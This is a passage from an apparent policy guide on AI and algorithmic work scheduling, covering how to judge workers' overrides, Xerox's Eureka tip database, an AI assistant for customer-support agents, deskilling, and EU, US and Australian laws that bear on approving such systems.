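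The same method works for the fans if a rota decides which crew gets which alarm. Suppose another crew skipped 58 of its 60 lowest-rated alarms, and 12 of those fans failed. At that rate, about 21%, the model's 30 would have included about 6 failures. The technician's 3 now looks better, although a gap between such small numbers could easily be luck. The comparison is invalid if crews can choose their own alarms.

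An override can sometimes be judged by how the rejected option performs later. Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants who were passed over for someone with a lower rating but hired in a later month. Compared with red applicants hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. That counts against the managers' choices, though applicants still available months later may not be typical. A maintenance department could similarly check how a technician the dispatcher rejected for one job did on the next job of the same type.

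None of these methods will reliably assess one worker from a few dozen overrides. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues still considered most of the judges' individual scores too imprecise to rely on. An employer will learn more by pooling overrides that share a reason, such as "this customer needs the usual technician" or "the bearing sounds dry". If overrides for one reason keep turning out better than the system's choices, the employer can give workers more freedom to make them. If they keep turning out worse, it can ask for a second opinion on that kind of override without restricting the others.

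## Deciding whether to record the skill

If overrides made for the same reason keep turning out well, an employer may want to add that reason to the data, so the software can act on it without waiting for an override. A technician could log "bearing sounds dry" on every round, or the employer could fit microphones to the pumps. Either might be worth doing, but recording takes time, the record may leave out whatever made the skill work, and a worker who explains a skill fully may be helping the employer do without her.

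### The expert system Xerox's technicians didn't need

After Orr's fieldwork, Xerox did record some of what its copier technicians knew. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*, explain that the project began as an attempt to use artificial intelligence. Researchers built an expert system to run on a technician's laptop and help diagnose faults. When they watched technicians at work, they realized that it solved the wrong problem, because it dealt with faults already in the manual and not the unforeseen ones that technicians were solving themselves and telling each other about. The researchers decided that the technicians could be the expert system if they had somewhere to put their tips.

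Xerox's French division tried an early version, called Colombus, by comparing 40 technicians who had the tips with 40 matched colleagues who did not. The developers reported that those with the tips had about 10% lower parts costs and service times. Matching is weaker than random assignment, because the groups may differ in something nobody thought to match. The groups were also small, so if technicians' average costs typically vary by 20% either side of the mean, the true saving could plausibly be between 1% and 19%, though good matching would narrow that range.

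The full system, Eureka, launched in 1994. Every tip carried its author's name, and Whalen and Bobrow found that reputation was the strongest motive for contributing. Cox (2007), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, attributes the technicians' willingness to share to professional pride rather than financial reward. Xerox did not rely on paying for tips, which was probably fortunate, since a fixed payment per tip would have rewarded people for submitting many tips, whether or not they were any good.

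Expert technicians checked each submission. Whalen and Bobrow think it was crucial that these checkers were trusted peers rather than a distant group working for managers at headquarters. They credit Eureka with saving Xerox more than $100 million in service costs over a dozen years. But they developed Eureka themselves, so the French trial, despite its limits, is better evidence that the tips saved money.

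Managers were slower to see the point. According to Cox, Xerox had tried and failed to collect technicians' knowledge in other ways, such as at appraisals. An appraisal is a poor time to ask technicians how they depart from the manual. American managers kept doubting that technicians knew anything worth recording, and in Canada the researchers handed out Eureka on floppy disks without approval. When management finally accepted the idea, it wanted to deploy the system everywhere so quickly that technicians had less say in the design.

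### When a written fix repays the effort

A written fix saves time overall when

n × h > w + m + s

where n is the number of times a colleague uses it, h is the hours saved each time, w is the time to write and check it, m is the time to keep it up to date, and s is its share of the time people spend searching without finding anything.

Suppose a tip takes 3 hours to write and check, needs 1 hour of upkeep and adds 1 hour of fruitless searching. If each use saves 3 hours, the tip saves time overall by the second use. Xerox had many copiers of each model, so a new fault in one was likely to turn up in others. A factory with a single machine of its type might see a particular fault once in ten years, and by then the tip could be out of date. That factory would do better to send a second person along on the next difficult repair.

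### What a database of fixes drops

Cox compared Orr's account of the technicians with later accounts of Eureka, particularly a business school case study from 2000. The first two columns below follow Cox, and the third adds suggestions for what an employer could do about each loss.

| What Orr found | What Eureka held | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians worked out an explanation together by telling stories | A form with a problem, a cause and a solution | Keep time for technicians to talk, and let them ring each other during a job |
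| Much of the skill lay in dealing with customers | Technical fixes only | Let dispatchers send the technician a customer knows |
| Each machine had its own history and setting | One database for technicians worldwide | Keep a log with the machine |
| Listeners trusted a story because they knew who was telling it | A named author and approval by experts | Largely solved, at least where readers know the author |

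Cox accepts that Eureka worked, but he complains that the case study reduced an awkward finding about knowledge to the simple lesson that companies should buy a database, preferably from Xerox. He worked from published accounts, without direct access to the company, so he can show what the later versions left out but not what harm the omissions did. Technicians can also keep talking to each other once they have a database. Cox notes that they continued to use the radios from the Denver trial and valued them.

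The loss becomes serious if the employer treats the database as a replacement for the talk. One of Xerox's first reactions to Orr's findings was to put up posters telling technicians not to waste time on stories. Orr also saw that although the radios were meant to help technicians, once having them became a goal in itself, it could seem reasonable to pay for them by employing fewer technicians.

The rigid form is no longer necessary. A language model can search transcripts of rambling stories about similar faults and find the relevant one, but somebody still has to tell the story near a microphone.

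### An assistant trained on the best agents' conversations

Software can also learn from what skilled people do without their having to explain it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known test of this. It covers 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Some had access to an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore. Most of those agents got access between autumn 2020 and early 2021.

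The assistant was a version of GPT-3, an early large language model. Its developers trained it further on the company's past chats, labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The model could therefore learn habits that good agents might never have listed, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, but the least skilled fifth gained 36% and the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. With the assistant, the most skilled and most experienced agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

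Managers chose who got the assistant first, and the agents they chose were already faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each agent with their own earlier record, which lowered the estimated gain from 24% to 15%. A small randomized pilot gave similar results. The assistant used GPT-3, which is far behind current models, so the size of the gain is out of date, but newer evidence also shows a benefit. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a trial at Alibaba that randomly assigned an assistant to some customer-service agents. Those who had it identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and got higher ratings.

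The pattern of gains suggests that the assistant passed some of the best agents' methods on to the others. The wording of chats by high- and low-skilled agents also became more alike, as their similarity score rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since a change in customers' questions could also change the wording.

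The main obstacle for an employer hoping to do the same with maintenance is the data. A support chat contains nearly everything the agent did, and the company knew how each one ended. Work orders often leave out much of what the technician did and how the job turned out, so a model trained on thousands of them would mostly learn how technicians fill in forms.

Rare problems are a further difficulty. The assistant cut chat times by about 14% for moderately uncommon topics, about 10% for the most common and 11% for the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle the common topics. For the rarest, the assistant had few past chats to learn from, and sometimes it made no suggestion. A maintenance department has far fewer examples than a company with 3 million chats, so its unusual faults are likely to resemble the rarest chat topics, with few examples to learn from.

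Skilled workers may also stop producing new methods for the software to learn from. The top agents followed more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. If they send an adequate suggestion instead of working out a better answer, the next version of the model learns from the previous version's output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of decline during their study, but it covered only the early months.

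### Cameras, screen recordings and paid experts

Since then, employers and AI companies have tried much harder to capture what workers know. In maintenance, the usual reason is that workers are retiring. *Manufacturers turn to AI as maintenance know-how fades* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on research by the analyst firm IoT Analytics, which sees interest shifting from predicting failures to preserving technicians' undocumented know-how. It puts the worldwide cost of unplanned industrial downtime at $1 trillion a year. That figure covers all unplanned downtime, so it doesn't show how much lost know-how costs.

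Some firms bring in experienced people to teach the software. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), a column by Sarah O'Connor, describes an experiment at the investment firm Bridgewater. General-purpose models picked out relevant financial news correctly only about half the time, and more detailed instructions didn't help. A smaller model that Bridgewater trained with its own experts reached about 85%. The result supports learning from examples over asking for rules, although "correct" here may mean little more than agreeing with those same experts. At Ford, automated quality systems were not performing well enough, and the company rehired veteran engineers. O'Connor writes that they returned to train the systems rather than replace them. Human Resources Director's *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces* (2026) puts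 their number at 350.

Other companies film manual work. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that a start-up called Memories.ai pays gig workers to make first-person videos, and that its customers include three leading AI labs. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, India, that had workers wear cameras while they packed aprons. One of them, Shoba Kirubakaran, was wearing a camera for the third time when a reporter explained that the footage would train robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said.

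A head camera records where a fitter's hands go, but not how hard they pull on a spanner or how a bolt feels just before it shears, which Collins would call somatic knowledge. An employer considering cameras should first ask whether the skill is visible. Folding an apron probably is, but greasing a pump by ear is not.

In April 2026, Meta told its American staff that it would collect their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots to give AI models examples of how people use computers. Nobody could opt out on a company laptop. *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), Token Runner's compilation of press reports, points out that Meta announced the same month that it would cut about 10% of its workforce. Nothing in those reports shows that the recording led to the cuts, but the timing gave staff little reason to believe it hadn't.

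More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the programme. They worried about passwords and immigration documents as well as their jobs, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the data, including private conversations. The programme was still suspended as of September, and Meta said taking part would be optional if it resumed. The company has not explained how it used the recordings.

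### Who owns the result, and who gets paid

Whalen and Bobrow wrote that Eureka would "literally be owned by the work community itself". They meant that technicians wrote the tips, checked them and cared about the result. This ownership didn't include the commercial rights, since Xerox later offered the system for sale. A worker who is told that a database will "belong to the team" should ask whether the team can stop the employer from selling it, using it in appraisals or training a model on it.

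The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that now pay professionals to teach their work to AI models. Token Runner cites a range of $20 to $200 an hour for typical trainers. Kirubakaran earns $90 a month working six days a week, which a trainer at the bottom of that range makes in four and a half hours. The trainers know what they are selling and can refuse, whereas Kirubakaran's employer told her to put the camera on.

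The case of the support agents in the GPT-3 study shows a less obvious unfairness. Bonuses for speed and resolved problems made up an estimated 20% to 40% of their pay. The top performers supplied the most valuable training examples, but their own productivity hardly changed, so they had little chance of a larger bonus. Less skilled agents had a better chance, at least until managers raised the targets, which is common when many people meet them. The study has no data on individual pay, so the effect on bonuses is an inference from the bonus rules. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may need to pay people for contributing to a model's training.

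They also calculate that the company could have handled the same number of chats with 12% fewer working hours. We don't know whether it cut jobs, and better service might have led customers to ask more questions. But the company could have made a 12% cut without dismissing anyone. Industry estimates suggest that about 60% of call-centre agents leave each year, or roughly 5% a month, so an employer could reach 12% in under three months by not replacing them. A promise that "nobody will be laid off because of this system" would protect current employees but not the number of jobs.

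The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Token Runner quotes, expects AI to replace far more people than are employed to train it. O'Connor is more hopeful about the near future. She argues that workers whose knowledge is hard to write down have more bargaining power than they may realize, because an employer can't extract that knowledge without their cooperation. Both could be right, since the bargaining power may last only until the training is finished. It is also greatest for people like the Ford veterans, whom the company had already missed, and much smaller for someone whose skill a camera can capture in a few shifts.

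### Recognition or surveillance

Recording a skill can benefit workers as well as expose them. Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss, in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), point out that people may see a worker every day and still take the work for granted, as often happens with nurses. Making such work visible can win it recognition and a share of the budget, but it can also make the work easier to monitor and add to the paperwork. The same log of the minutes a nurse spends calming frightened patients could be used to justify hiring another nurse or setting a target for calming patients faster.

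Workers reveal things to researchers they trust, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who also worked at Xerox, warned in 1995 that companies might use the findings to increase surveillance and control. As Cox explains, the researcher cannot predict what management will do with the findings. In Denver, Orr gave managers no radios as a precaution.

Workers have historical grounds for caution about having their skill recorded. In the early 20th century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches to write down what workers knew. Employers used the results to dictate how to do each job and how long it should take, and strikes followed. According to The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026), staff are now under growing pressure to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information. *Employees Conceal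 Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reports that some respond by keeping their expertise even from colleagues. If that becomes common in a workplace, an attempt to record skill could lead workers to share less of it than before.

Eureka put the author's name on each tip, and technicians liked this because it brought them credit. They chose what to submit and when, so a failed attempt or a slow afternoon never reached the database. A system that attaches a name to every keystroke, by contrast, produces a record that a manager could use for discipline. An employer that wants to share useful fixes can usually do so with a voluntary record like Eureka's. If it insists on continuous recording, the reviewer should ask what the extra data is for.

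### How novices lose the practice they need

Even a perfect record won't preserve a skill if nobody gets to practise it. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) compared how surgical trainees learned conventional and robotic surgery. Beane observed five hospital sites over two years and interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In conventional open surgery, trainees learned by doing more and more of the operation. In robotic surgery, the surgeon at the console needs much less help, so trainees did far less and the approved way of learning stopped working.

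Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot, in ways their hospitals discouraged. They specialized early at the expense of general training, rehearsed away from the operating theatre, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. The robots were not AI, and surgeons controlled them throughout. Trainees lost practice because the new equipment let one expert do the work of two. Scheduling software can also deprive trainees of practice by always choosing the fastest technician.

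More recent evidence suggests that experienced people can lose skill too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

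The customer-support agents, by contrast, seemed to gain skill from using the assistant. When it broke down, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had it, and the benefit grew with months of use. Agents who had usually ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are rough, and they measure speed, not whether the agents solved the problem. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI always erodes skill.

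A likely reason for the difference is that the support agents kept doing the job. They read a suggestion, decided whether to send it, and saw how the customer reacted, while Beane's trainees mostly watched. A technician who gets a diagnosis on a phone could be in either position, depending on whether she still has to examine the machine and think. One way to keep her thinking is to have her enter her own diagnosis before the software displays its answer. This takes a minute and also produces the independent log that ExpertTest needs.

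The scheduler also has to leave room for practice. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, the dispatcher's schedule took 8 hours more than the minimum because it gave Ben four of the 24 hard jobs. That practice becomes useful if Ana leaves and Ben has to do all 24. At 5 hours each, they would take him 120 hours. If practice has cut his time to 4 hours each, they would take 96, and the 24 hours saved would equal the extra time from three rounds of the dispatcher's schedule.

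An employer can build practice into the schedule by having the software assign each newer technician a minimum number of hard jobs every month, with a colleague to call on. The employer can also switch off the recommendations for a few low-risk jobs each quarter and compare the results with earlier ones. Support agents' skills became visible only because their AI assistant happened to crash. A planned test avoids waiting for a crash and would also let the employer check whether the repairs lasted.

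## What the law requires before deployment

Few laws require an employer to run a test like that. Most of the relevant rules protect workers' safety, privacy and equal treatment, and a scheduling system can comply with all of them while regularly sending the wrong technician. An approver needs to know whether each law requires anyone to look for what the data omits. If none does, this check will happen only if the employer chooses to do it.

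### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on AI uses it lists as high-risk. Point 4 of Annex III, on employment, covers recruitment software. It also covers AI intended to make decisions about someone's terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to monitor and evaluate workers, or "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics".

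These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, they start in August 2028. The duties will generally apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline. A private employer that installs a scheduler this winter may therefore never have to meet them.

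Article 10, on data, comes closest to covering unrecorded skill. The provider, usually the vendor, must document where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. It must also state what the data is supposed to measure and identify any gaps that would prevent compliance with the Act. The data must be representative and, as far as possible, complete for the system's purpose and setting. A vendor who took these requirements seriously would have to state that its scheduler uses job time as a proxy for skill.

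But the Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights. Sending Ben to a signal fault that Ana would have fixed faster is unlikely to breach it unless someone is hurt or treated unfairly. If the system was built without training a model, Article 10 applies only to the test data. The Act also doesn't require the vendor to go out with a crew.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That may help a vendor check whether a scheduler treats men and women differently, but it won't show which workers are good at finding intermittent faults.

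Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. However, they do not have to be the technicians or dispatchers who know what the data omits. The legal power to override the system also does little good if staff lack the time to use it.

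Article 26 sets out the employer's own duties. Employers must inform workers, ensure human oversight, give the overseers training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives a slightly incomplete list that includes only informing workers and ensuring human oversight.

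The duty on input data could matter a great deal in maintenance, since the employer controls the work orders. An employer whose staff close nearly every job on a Friday would have to consider whether the closing dates are fit for a scheduler to use. The duty to inform workers is weaker, because the employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system, but the Act doesn't require it to ask them anything.

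### A scheduler and a maintenance model at the edge of the Act

A scheduler may not count as AI under the Act if it uses only people's availability and job codes, which show the types of work each person may do. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and some conventional optimizers and rule-based programs fall outside that definition. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, identify this as one of the gaps in workers' protection.

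Even if the scheduler counts as AI, it is probably outside the employment entry, though the duties haven't started and the wording leaves room for argument. Availability isn't obviously behaviour or a personal trait. A code showing that someone may work on high-voltage equipment is closer to a characteristic, but it records a formal qualification, not a judgment about the person. The case for including the scheduler is stronger if workers have no guaranteed hours, because the shifts the software assigns then determine what they earn.

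Adding an efficiency score based on each technician's past jobs would change the answer, because the software would then allocate tasks by individual behaviour, which the entry plainly covers.

A scheduler that treats a veteran and a newcomer as interchangeable may fall outside the Act, while one that tries to account for the veteran's skill is subject to its full set of duties. There is good reason for the distinction, since individual scores also make surveillance and discrimination easier. But a vendor's statement that its product is "not high-risk" is not evidence that the product has enough information to assign work well.

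The second case is a model that reads a pump's sensors and opens a ticket when it predicts a fault. Its classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in the instructions and sales material. If the provider sells it for pump maintenance and the next free crew takes each ticket, the employment entry doesn't apply, even though the tickets determine where people work each day. The model could still be high-risk under a separate entry if it is a safety component in a water, gas or electricity supply.

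An employer can also make a system high-risk by changing what it is used for, for example by reconfiguring the model to send each ticket to whoever has closed similar ones fastest, or to rate technicians by their closing times. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties, including those on data. A maintenance manager could do this without realizing it, so a reviewer should ask about planned uses as well as current ones.

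### Rules for platforms, and the four states that met the deadline

The Platform Work Directive gives much stronger rights to people who find work through apps such as Uber. Platforms must disclose the main parameters behind automated decisions and the relative importance of each parameter, which is close to disclosing the objective function and its weights. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) also lists the rights to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. If the app marked a courier as late, the courier could use these rights to explain that the loading bay closes at noon.

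At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. This gives someone outside the company a chance to find out what the system leaves out, but only after it has been running for a while.

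EU states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli (*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026) counted three that had done so, with about half of the other 24 still debating bills. Stawiska (*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026) put the final number at four. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Germany missed the deadline. Its upper house was still calling for a draft bill in the autumn, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (*Employees without Employers*, 2026).

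The delay matters because a worker can't normally enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. Even then, the directive doesn't cover an ordinary employer that schedules its own staff, such as a hospital or a factory with a maintenance crew.

### What already applies in ordinary workplaces

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any system that uses data about identifiable workers. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk, such as scoring workers automatically and basing important decisions on the scores. The employer must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. Where appropriate, the employer must also seek the views of the workers or their representatives, who can then point out what the scores leave out.

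But the assessment mostly guards against collecting too much data. Under the GDPR, employers may hold only the personal data they need. A new field for colleagues' opinions of each technician might improve the schedule but make the processing harder to justify. As Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a system can also satisfy data-protection rules and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

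The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR too. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the changes would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used one of those rights, access to their own data, to defend their interests.

Workplace safety law covers more systems than AI law does, though it gets less attention in debates about AI. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to protect workers in every aspect of their work. Employers must also consult workers or their representatives about the health and safety consequences of planned new technology, whether or not it counts as AI. If a lower alarm threshold would send a railway crew onto the tracks more often, the employer has to assess that risk and consult before making the change. A technician who knows which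 alarms can wait can then tell the employer. The employer has no such duty if the knowledge missing from the system's data affects only costs.

Broader rules may follow. In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the European Parliament called for legislation covering workplaces generally. In *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the European Commission listed algorithmic management among five areas for a wider proposal. It said it wanted automated decisions to be more transparent and employees to be protected from excessive monitoring.

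Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported on 7 December that the Commission was due to publish its proposal for a quality jobs act on the 15th, and that unions were already asking it to rework the text. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a final version. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for writing it into national law. At that pace, new duties would reach ordinary employers at the end of 2031.

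### What a German works council can insist on

German employees can elect a works council, which has more power before deployment than any of these EU rules provide. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and to set when shifts begin and end. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

The employer must also inform the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes, and discuss the effects on employees with it. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI can bring in an expert without proving that it needs one. The employer pays, but the two sides must still agree on the person and the fee.

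These rights exist only where workers have elected a council, and many small firms have none. They also don't determine what the council will look for. If its members worry mainly about surveillance, they will probably negotiate about that and not about the worker knowledge missing from the system's data.

In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) describe a negotiation of this kind at a logistics company headquartered in Germany with more than 10,000 employees. The system, which they studied in 2022, used wearable devices and fixed sensors to recognize movements such as walking, bending and lifting, then calculated walking distances, waiting times and bottlenecks. It could also have monitored individual workers in real time.

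The works council's IT committee examined the software first. Management and the central works council then agreed to a pilot at four sites, subject to the consent of each local council. After the pilot, they signed an agreement that made taking part voluntary, kept the data anonymous and banned measurement during breaks. The company could use the results only to improve the work process, not to monitor individuals. Management also promised not to cut staff.

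The agreement probably improved the data as well as protecting the workers. Process engineers said that workers who distrusted the measurement left the devices off, removed sensors or deliberately worked more slowly. Some workers at this company still called themselves "lab rats". They went along with the measurement mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders, not because they understood its purpose.

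The company looked for some of what the sensors would miss. It surveyed workers beforehand about awkward workstations, machine problems and waiting times, and engineers visited the site to see the process. But after the two weeks of measurement, engineers and local managers interpreted the charts and proposed new layouts, packaging machines and racking without involving the workers. A worker who knew a good reason for a long walk between two shelves had no formal chance to explain it before the engineers drew up a layout without it.

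Krzywdzinski and colleagues advise workers' representatives to press for involvement in how a company uses such a system, as well as for data protection. They studied one company and formally interviewed managers, engineers and data scientists, but no shop-floor workers. Still, a works council could easily ask for workers to attend the meetings where engineers interpret the data.

### American states, New South Wales and the ILO

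The United States has no comparable federal law on scheduling software. The most relevant state rules are California's privacy regulations. From 1 January 2027, their requirements for automated decisions apply when technology replaces, or largely replaces, human decisions about assigning work to employees. Covered employers must notify workers beforehand and assess the risks to privacy.

These requirements don't apply to software if a person who understands its output reviews that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This exemption gives employers a reason to keep a dispatcher who knows things the software doesn't. But the review has to be real, and a dispatcher who approves 400 assignments in two hours has only 18 seconds for each.

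Other state laws have narrower aims. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI that discriminates in employment decisions and required employers to tell workers when they use AI in those decisions. California and New York require large warehouses to give workers a written description of their quotas and ban quotas that prevent them from taking breaks. These laws help workers find out what an employer measures, but they don't require anyone to look for what it fails to measure. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 and postponed it before it took effect, so employers there should check the current text.

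New South Wales regulates "digital work systems", which include ordinary software as well as AI, through its workplace safety law. Businesses must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the way such a system allocates work doesn't endanger workers' health and safety. They must consider excessive workloads, performance metrics and monitoring. Unions gain a right to inspect systems when they suspect a breach. Employers should check which provisions are in force.

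A hotel could break such a law if its app ignored the walk between floors and gave housekeepers too much to do. The hotel would therefore have a legal reason to find out what the app leaves out, but not to ask whether an experienced housekeeper knows a better order for the rooms.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, decided in 2025 to draft a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final discussion for June 2026. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, and they bind only the countries that ratify. A convention adopted in June 2026 couldn't bind anyone by December, and even once in force it wouldn't cover ordinary employers.

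The two borderline systems come out differently under these laws:

| Law | Scheduler using availability and job codes | Maintenance model that issues tickets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, employment entry | Probably not covered | Not covered unless it also assigns or rates individual workers |
| Platform Work Directive | Covered only on a digital labour platform | Covered only on a digital labour platform |
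| GDPR impact assessment | Perhaps not required if it scores nobody | Required if it scores technicians and the scores affect them significantly |
| EU workplace safety law | Covered where shifts affect health, as with night work | Covered where tickets send people into danger |
| German works council | Must agree to the shift times | Must agree if the tickets can show who did what and when |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Covered if nobody properly reviews the assignments | Covered only if it also chooses the technician |
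| New South Wales safety law | Covered | Covered if the tickets allocate work |

### Employers' objections about cost and delay

European employers argue that they already have too many rules to follow. In a survey cited by BusinessEurope (2026), the main employers' federation, 68% of respondents rated the cost of risk assessment, documentation and prevention for health and safety as high or very high. The figure reflects respondents' opinions, covers far more than software, and leaves out the benefits of preventing accidents. But a small firm may well find it expensive to assess a scheduler properly, because much of the work is the same whether it has 20 workers or 2,000.

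The *Position paper on AI and algorithmic management at work* (2026) from BDA, Germany's employers' association, calls for cross-references between the GDPR, the AI Act, safety law and other laws so that companies don't have to do the same thing twice. BDA's *Position paper on the European Commission's proposed Quality Jobs Act* (2026) adds that numerous EU and national rules already cover AI at work.

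Aloisi and De Stefano reply that each of the main EU laws protects some workers but none covers every tool in ordinary employment. Both sides have a point. An efficiency score for German technicians could soon need an impact assessment, a notice under the AI Act and a works-council agreement, while a simple scheduler in a country with weaker consultation rights might need almost nothing. Cross-references between the laws would reduce the German employer's paperwork but wouldn't fill the gap in protection in the other country. The AI Act already includes one such cross-reference, which lets employers use the vendor's information in their GDPR assessment.

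Legislators have also accepted part of the argument about cost. The Omnibus eased the requirements for some businesses and delayed the high-risk duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Aloisi and De Stefano cite newer evidence than the logistics case on whether consultation makes a system less productive. An OECD experiment in three German firms found that consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to show how consultation would affect productivity elsewhere, especially where managers and workers have no practice in negotiating.

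Delay is a real cost too, but an employer can compare it with the cost of a mistake. In the earlier example of the pumps that a technician greases by ear, fewer visits would save $80,000 a year if the model was right and lose $120,000 a year if it was wrong. A three-month review would cost $20,000 in postponed savings if the model was right. If it was wrong, and the company would otherwise have taken a year to notice, the review would prevent a $120,000 loss. Leaving aside the reviewers' pay, the wait is worthwhile if the chance of such a mistake, p, satisfies

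p × 120,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000

which means any p above about 14%, or one in seven. That assumes the review would find the mistake. A review that covered only privacy and discrimination would probably miss it, because the greasing involves neither, and the company would then pay for both the delay and the failures.

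## Setting the conditions for approval

A review that looks for missing skill as well as privacy and discrimination ends with somebody deciding whether the system goes live, and on what terms. Before deciding, the approver can ask for a file containing:

- A statement of what the data omits, written by the developers and the employer together. It should name the proxies and the known gaps, such as return visits.
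- A study of the work, including the specific claims it produced about unrecorded skill and who disputed them.
- Evidence on private information, from a test like ExpertTest or, where cases are too few, from interviews and inspected parts.
- The override terms, including who may change what and how the employer may use the log.
- A pilot plan, written before the pilot starts, that says which results would lead to approval.
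- A way back to the old method, with the time it would take and the names of the people who could still run it.

Approval should cover only the version and settings described in the file. If the employer later adds an input, changes the weights or starts using the scores in appraisals, the approver should reopen the parts of the file that the change affects.

### A shop rota and a railway signal

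For a shop with eight staff, the whole file might fit on one page. If the software leaves Saturday afternoon short-staffed, everyone can see the gap when the rota goes up, and the owner can fix it by hand. If a forecast wrongly postpones a signal inspection, the mistake may go unnoticed for months, and the passengers who bear the risk have no say.

| Part of the file | Shop rota | Maintenance of railway signals |
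|---|---|---|
| What the data omits | A few lines, such as who can't work together | Every field, threshold and label, with known gaps |
| Study of the work | An hour with whoever writes the rota now, and a chat with two staff | Two weeks with contrasting crews, including nights, plus interviews about hard cases |
| Private information | None needed | Technicians' sealed predictions, checked against inspected parts |
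| Overrides | The manager can change any shift | Technicians can add visits, but need a second opinion to cancel one |
| Pilot | Alternate weeks for two months | Forecasts that nobody acts on at first, then a gradual start on low-risk equipment |
| Way back | Keep the old spreadsheet | Keep the inspection schedule, the staff to carry it out, and regular practice |

To judge whether the system is safe, it is better for the railway to let the software make forecasts in the background while crews keep to the old inspections, then count the defects the crews find on signals the software would have left alone. A lack of accidents can't show that the system is safe, because after 300 jobs without a dangerous failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100.

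### Running the pilot

The employer has to keep using the old method for a comparison group throughout the pilot, because last year's figures come from a different workload. For a task-assignment system, the employer can randomly divide both the workers and the jobs into two groups. The dispatcher then assigns one group's jobs, and the software assigns the other's. If only the workers were divided, the software might get better results because its group had easier jobs.

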